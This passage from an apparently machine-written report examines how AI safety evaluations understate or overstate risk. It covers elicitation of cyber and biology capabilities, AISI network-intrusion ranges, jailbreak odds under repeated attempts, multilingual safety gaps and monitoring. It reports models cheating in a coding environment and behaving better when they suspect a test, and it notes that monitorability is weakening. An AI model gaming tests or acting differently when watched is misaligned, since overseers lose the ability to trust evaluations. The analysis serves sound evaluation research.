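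Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might do better. Their training set was small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and their agents had only basic tools. An attacker could also train the model on the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The team doubts that more biology data would bring quick gains, because o4-mini, which had about twice as much, did no better than gpt-oss on biology tests. But that comparison covers biology data in general, and the filtered documents may matter more.

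The claim that gpt-oss adds little to what other open-weight models can already do is also problematic, because the team didn't fine-tune those models. It compared one lower bound with another, and the difference between two lower bounds isn't a bound on the true difference. Suppose gpt-oss scores 50 and its best rival 48. If full effort would raise them to 70 and 55, the true difference is 15 points instead of 2. If it would raise both to 70, there is no difference. Wallace and colleagues expect most differences in set-up to favour gpt-oss, which makes overstating gpt-oss's lead more likely than understating it. They also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could still reach a dangerous level.

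### How tools and attempts change the result

Elicitation can make a larger difference in cybersecurity than it did for gpt-oss. In the Naptime project described earlier, better scaffolding and repeated attempts raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 100%. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a more recent test, in which the consulting firm had each model try to break into a defended corporate network, one command at a time and without supporting software. Only Anthropic's Claude Mythos completed the intrusion. The firm then gave the 15th-ranked model an attack harness, software that helps a model carry out an intrusion, and that model matched Mythos.

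Booz Allen deliberately measured what the models could do alone, but misusers can choose their tools. If a developer clears a model because it ranks well below a dangerous one, cheap software may be able to close that gap. The risk from an open-weight model can also rise after release as other people build better harnesses for it.

Worst-case estimates also depend on the number of attempts. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported running Claude Mythos Preview ten times on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. The model finished three times and completed 22 steps on average. If each run had a 30% chance of success, a tester who made only three runs would have about a 34% chance of seeing no success, while an attacker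 who made ten would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Even ten runs give an imprecise estimate, since three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

Wallace and colleagues extrapolated from repeated attempts to estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 tries at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them at least once. They consider this feasible for a well-funded attacker privately searching open-source code for flaws. Needing that many tries would probably deter an intruder who has to stay unnoticed on a live system.

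The refusal rates that developers publish often don't show how much an attacker would gain by trying repeatedly. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of getting past a refusal, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who repeated similar jailbreaks would probably have a lower chance, while one who learned from each refusal, like those in Jain and colleagues' tests on AI agents, might have a higher one.

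### The Zero Energy test

The Last Ones was a weakly defended network in which the designers had planted a route for attackers to find. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no planted route. The models were told only to gain administrative control of a fictional company's research systems, and they had to do so without human help.

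Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. If the runs were independent, the 12 successes give 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network is at least 78%. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

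The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although the institute notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives a reason to take that caveat seriously. It reports that Sol had a 17% success rate on "hard" challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 39% for GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges.

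Several conditions made Zero Energy easier than a real attack. The institute had disabled the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network for intruders. The institute had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it didn't work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router let the models disguise their traffic as internal and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

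Other conditions may have made the task harder. The models had no internet access, and the network had fewer ways in because it was smaller than most and had no cloud systems or real users. According to Thesis9, the institute describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". It thinks better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve them.

That floor applies to Zero Energy as the institute configured it. The institute didn't test the models against a company with an alert security team, and their success there could be much lower. In the next version, it plans to separate two of the difficulties by testing one starting point outside the network and another with a foothold already inside.

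### Models that recognise tests

Giving a model more tools and attempts won't reveal a dangerous behaviour if the model avoids it whenever it detects a test. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception might appear harmless during an evaluation and behave differently after release. The evaluation would then have a coverage error, because it would leave out the situations the model treats as real.

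Models now often consider that they might be in a test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview privately did so in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The percentages come from different tests, so they don't measure how fast this recognition is increasing.

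A model may also suspect a test without changing what it does, so Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity for signs that recognising a test had influenced a choice. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In the post, cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't correct the measured risk for the effect.

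*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards. In a programming environment designed to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made almost no difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers one environment and one added line. In this experiment, a tester whose prompts all revealed the test in this way would have measured about a fifth of Fable 5.2's rate without the line. Even 34% may be too low, since the model could have recognised the trap without being told.

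A large test can also be much less informative if the model recognises it. Suppose a model passes 1,000 test cases, but suspects a test in 960 of them and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 40 cases provide evidence about how it behaves when it does not suspect a test. For those 40 cases, the zero-failure formula gives an upper limit of 7.2% on the failure rate, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 informative cases. If the model is equally suspicious in ordinary use, it will usually behave well there too, so evaluators would need to measure how often it suspects a test during real work.

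Anthropic lists the problem among the limitations in its *Risk Report* (2026), under the heading "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

### Which users the tests leave out

Testers may also study the wrong population. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the people a test's designers had in mind and the people who will use the system. Medicine has had the same problem with pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on people with light skin, and a later study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones.

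To look for a similar gap in AI safety tests, Gaikwad gave 75 HarmBench requests to the small open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An automatic judge labelled none of its English answers unsafe. When a program translated the requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, the judge labelled 35 of 375 answers (9.3%) unsafe. A developer who tested only in English would have missed these 35 answers, which included between five and eight from each language.

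The size of the gap is uncertain. The judge was a small model, and nobody checked its labels against native speakers' judgements. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, nearly all the apparent successes of translation attacks disappeared under a stricter judge, so some of the 35 may be false alarms. The statistical test also treats the 375 answers as independent, although they respond to the same 75 requests in five languages. But Gaikwad argues that machine translation loses slang and local references, so prompts written by native speakers might expose more failures.

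Gaikwad's broader claim is that automated red teams search a fixed list of harms efficiently but don't detect missing categories. In this report's terms, they reduce search error but not coverage error. The experiment supports only part of this claim, because it translated an existing English list and couldn't have found a new category of harm. It does show that a developer can check more languages with little time and computing power, since the whole test took about two hours on a laptop. Finding harms that nobody has listed probably requires testers who know the places where people will use the model.

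### Margins, rules and monitoring

When tests may understate a model's risk, developers sometimes act before a test proves that the model is dangerous. While preparing to release Astra, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. OpenAI increased its testing of safeguards, and the Zero Energy results later supported a Critical rating.

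Anthropic took a similar approach with Claude Fable 5.1. Its *System Card* (2026) explains that the company chose "a wider safety margin" for the classifiers that block dangerous requests because the model has stronger cybersecurity skills. As a result, the classifiers also block some harmless requests.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a more formal requirement for safety margins. Companies can sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories commit to using state-of-the-art elicitation and to matching the elicitation abilities of the misusers they are considering. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation, later improvements in capability and possible safeguard failures. They also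 commit to independent outside evaluation, with some exceptions, and to monitoring models after release.

The code doesn't set a size for the margin, and the evidence makes it hard to choose one. Aircraft engineers have estimates of how wrong each aerodynamic coefficient could be, but AI developers have nothing comparable for elicitation. Elicitation raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 95 percentage points on one benchmark and gpt-oss's by no more than four on others, so a margin that would be ample for gpt-oss would be far too small for GPT-4 Turbo.

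Outsiders also can't calculate how much room an estimate leaves for error unless the developer states what result would cross its risk threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes this complaint about Anthropic's biology tests for Mythos 5.2. In one, teams had 16 hours to complete a demanding research task with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 remained below its second biological risk threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but wants to know what result would have crossed it.

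Outside testers can find what a developer's own team misses, though their results also depend on elicitation. Monitoring after release can catch some of what both miss. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that developers should rely less on tests before release and more on gradual deployment, live data, incident handling and repeated authorisation. OpenAI already refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers higher-risk, and monitors more of the context around each request.

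Developers can't monitor people who run an open-weight model on their own computers. Even for hosted models, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch an AI agent's misbehaviour are weakening, some of them faster than expected. A developer who relies on monitoring to make up for a less certain test should therefore test the monitoring too.

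### When cautious assumptions overstate the risk

An estimate can be too high if it combines several unfavourable assumptions that would rarely all hold at once. Zero Energy's attacker had no safeguards to overcome and no defenders to avoid. After the earlier Mythos Preview test, the UK institute said its ranges were easier targets than real networks because they lacked active defenders and common defensive tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The institute concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had gained access.

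Testing without safeguards is still reasonable if some misusers are likely to bypass them or steal the model's weights. But the result applies only to those misusers, and a developer needs a separate test of the safeguards to estimate what an ordinary subscriber could do. Similarly, Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who could spend millions of dollars and assemble specialist data. A group with those resources might be able to get the same help elsewhere, so its success with gpt-oss would reveal little about how much the release increased the danger.

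Scores on written tests can also overstate what someone could do in a laboratory. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored higher than experts on questions about biological threats but not on finding errors in lab protocols. In the Mythos 5.2 exercise, most participants believed they couldn't have finished without the model, but no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Overestimating risk leads to restrictions that also hinder legitimate work. A security engineer looking for flaws in a company's own network may send the same requests as an intruder. OpenAI and Anthropic try to reduce this problem by giving approved users versions with fewer restrictions. This limits how many people can use the full capability, but the developer then has to consider how badly an approved user, or someone who steals that user's account, could misuse it.
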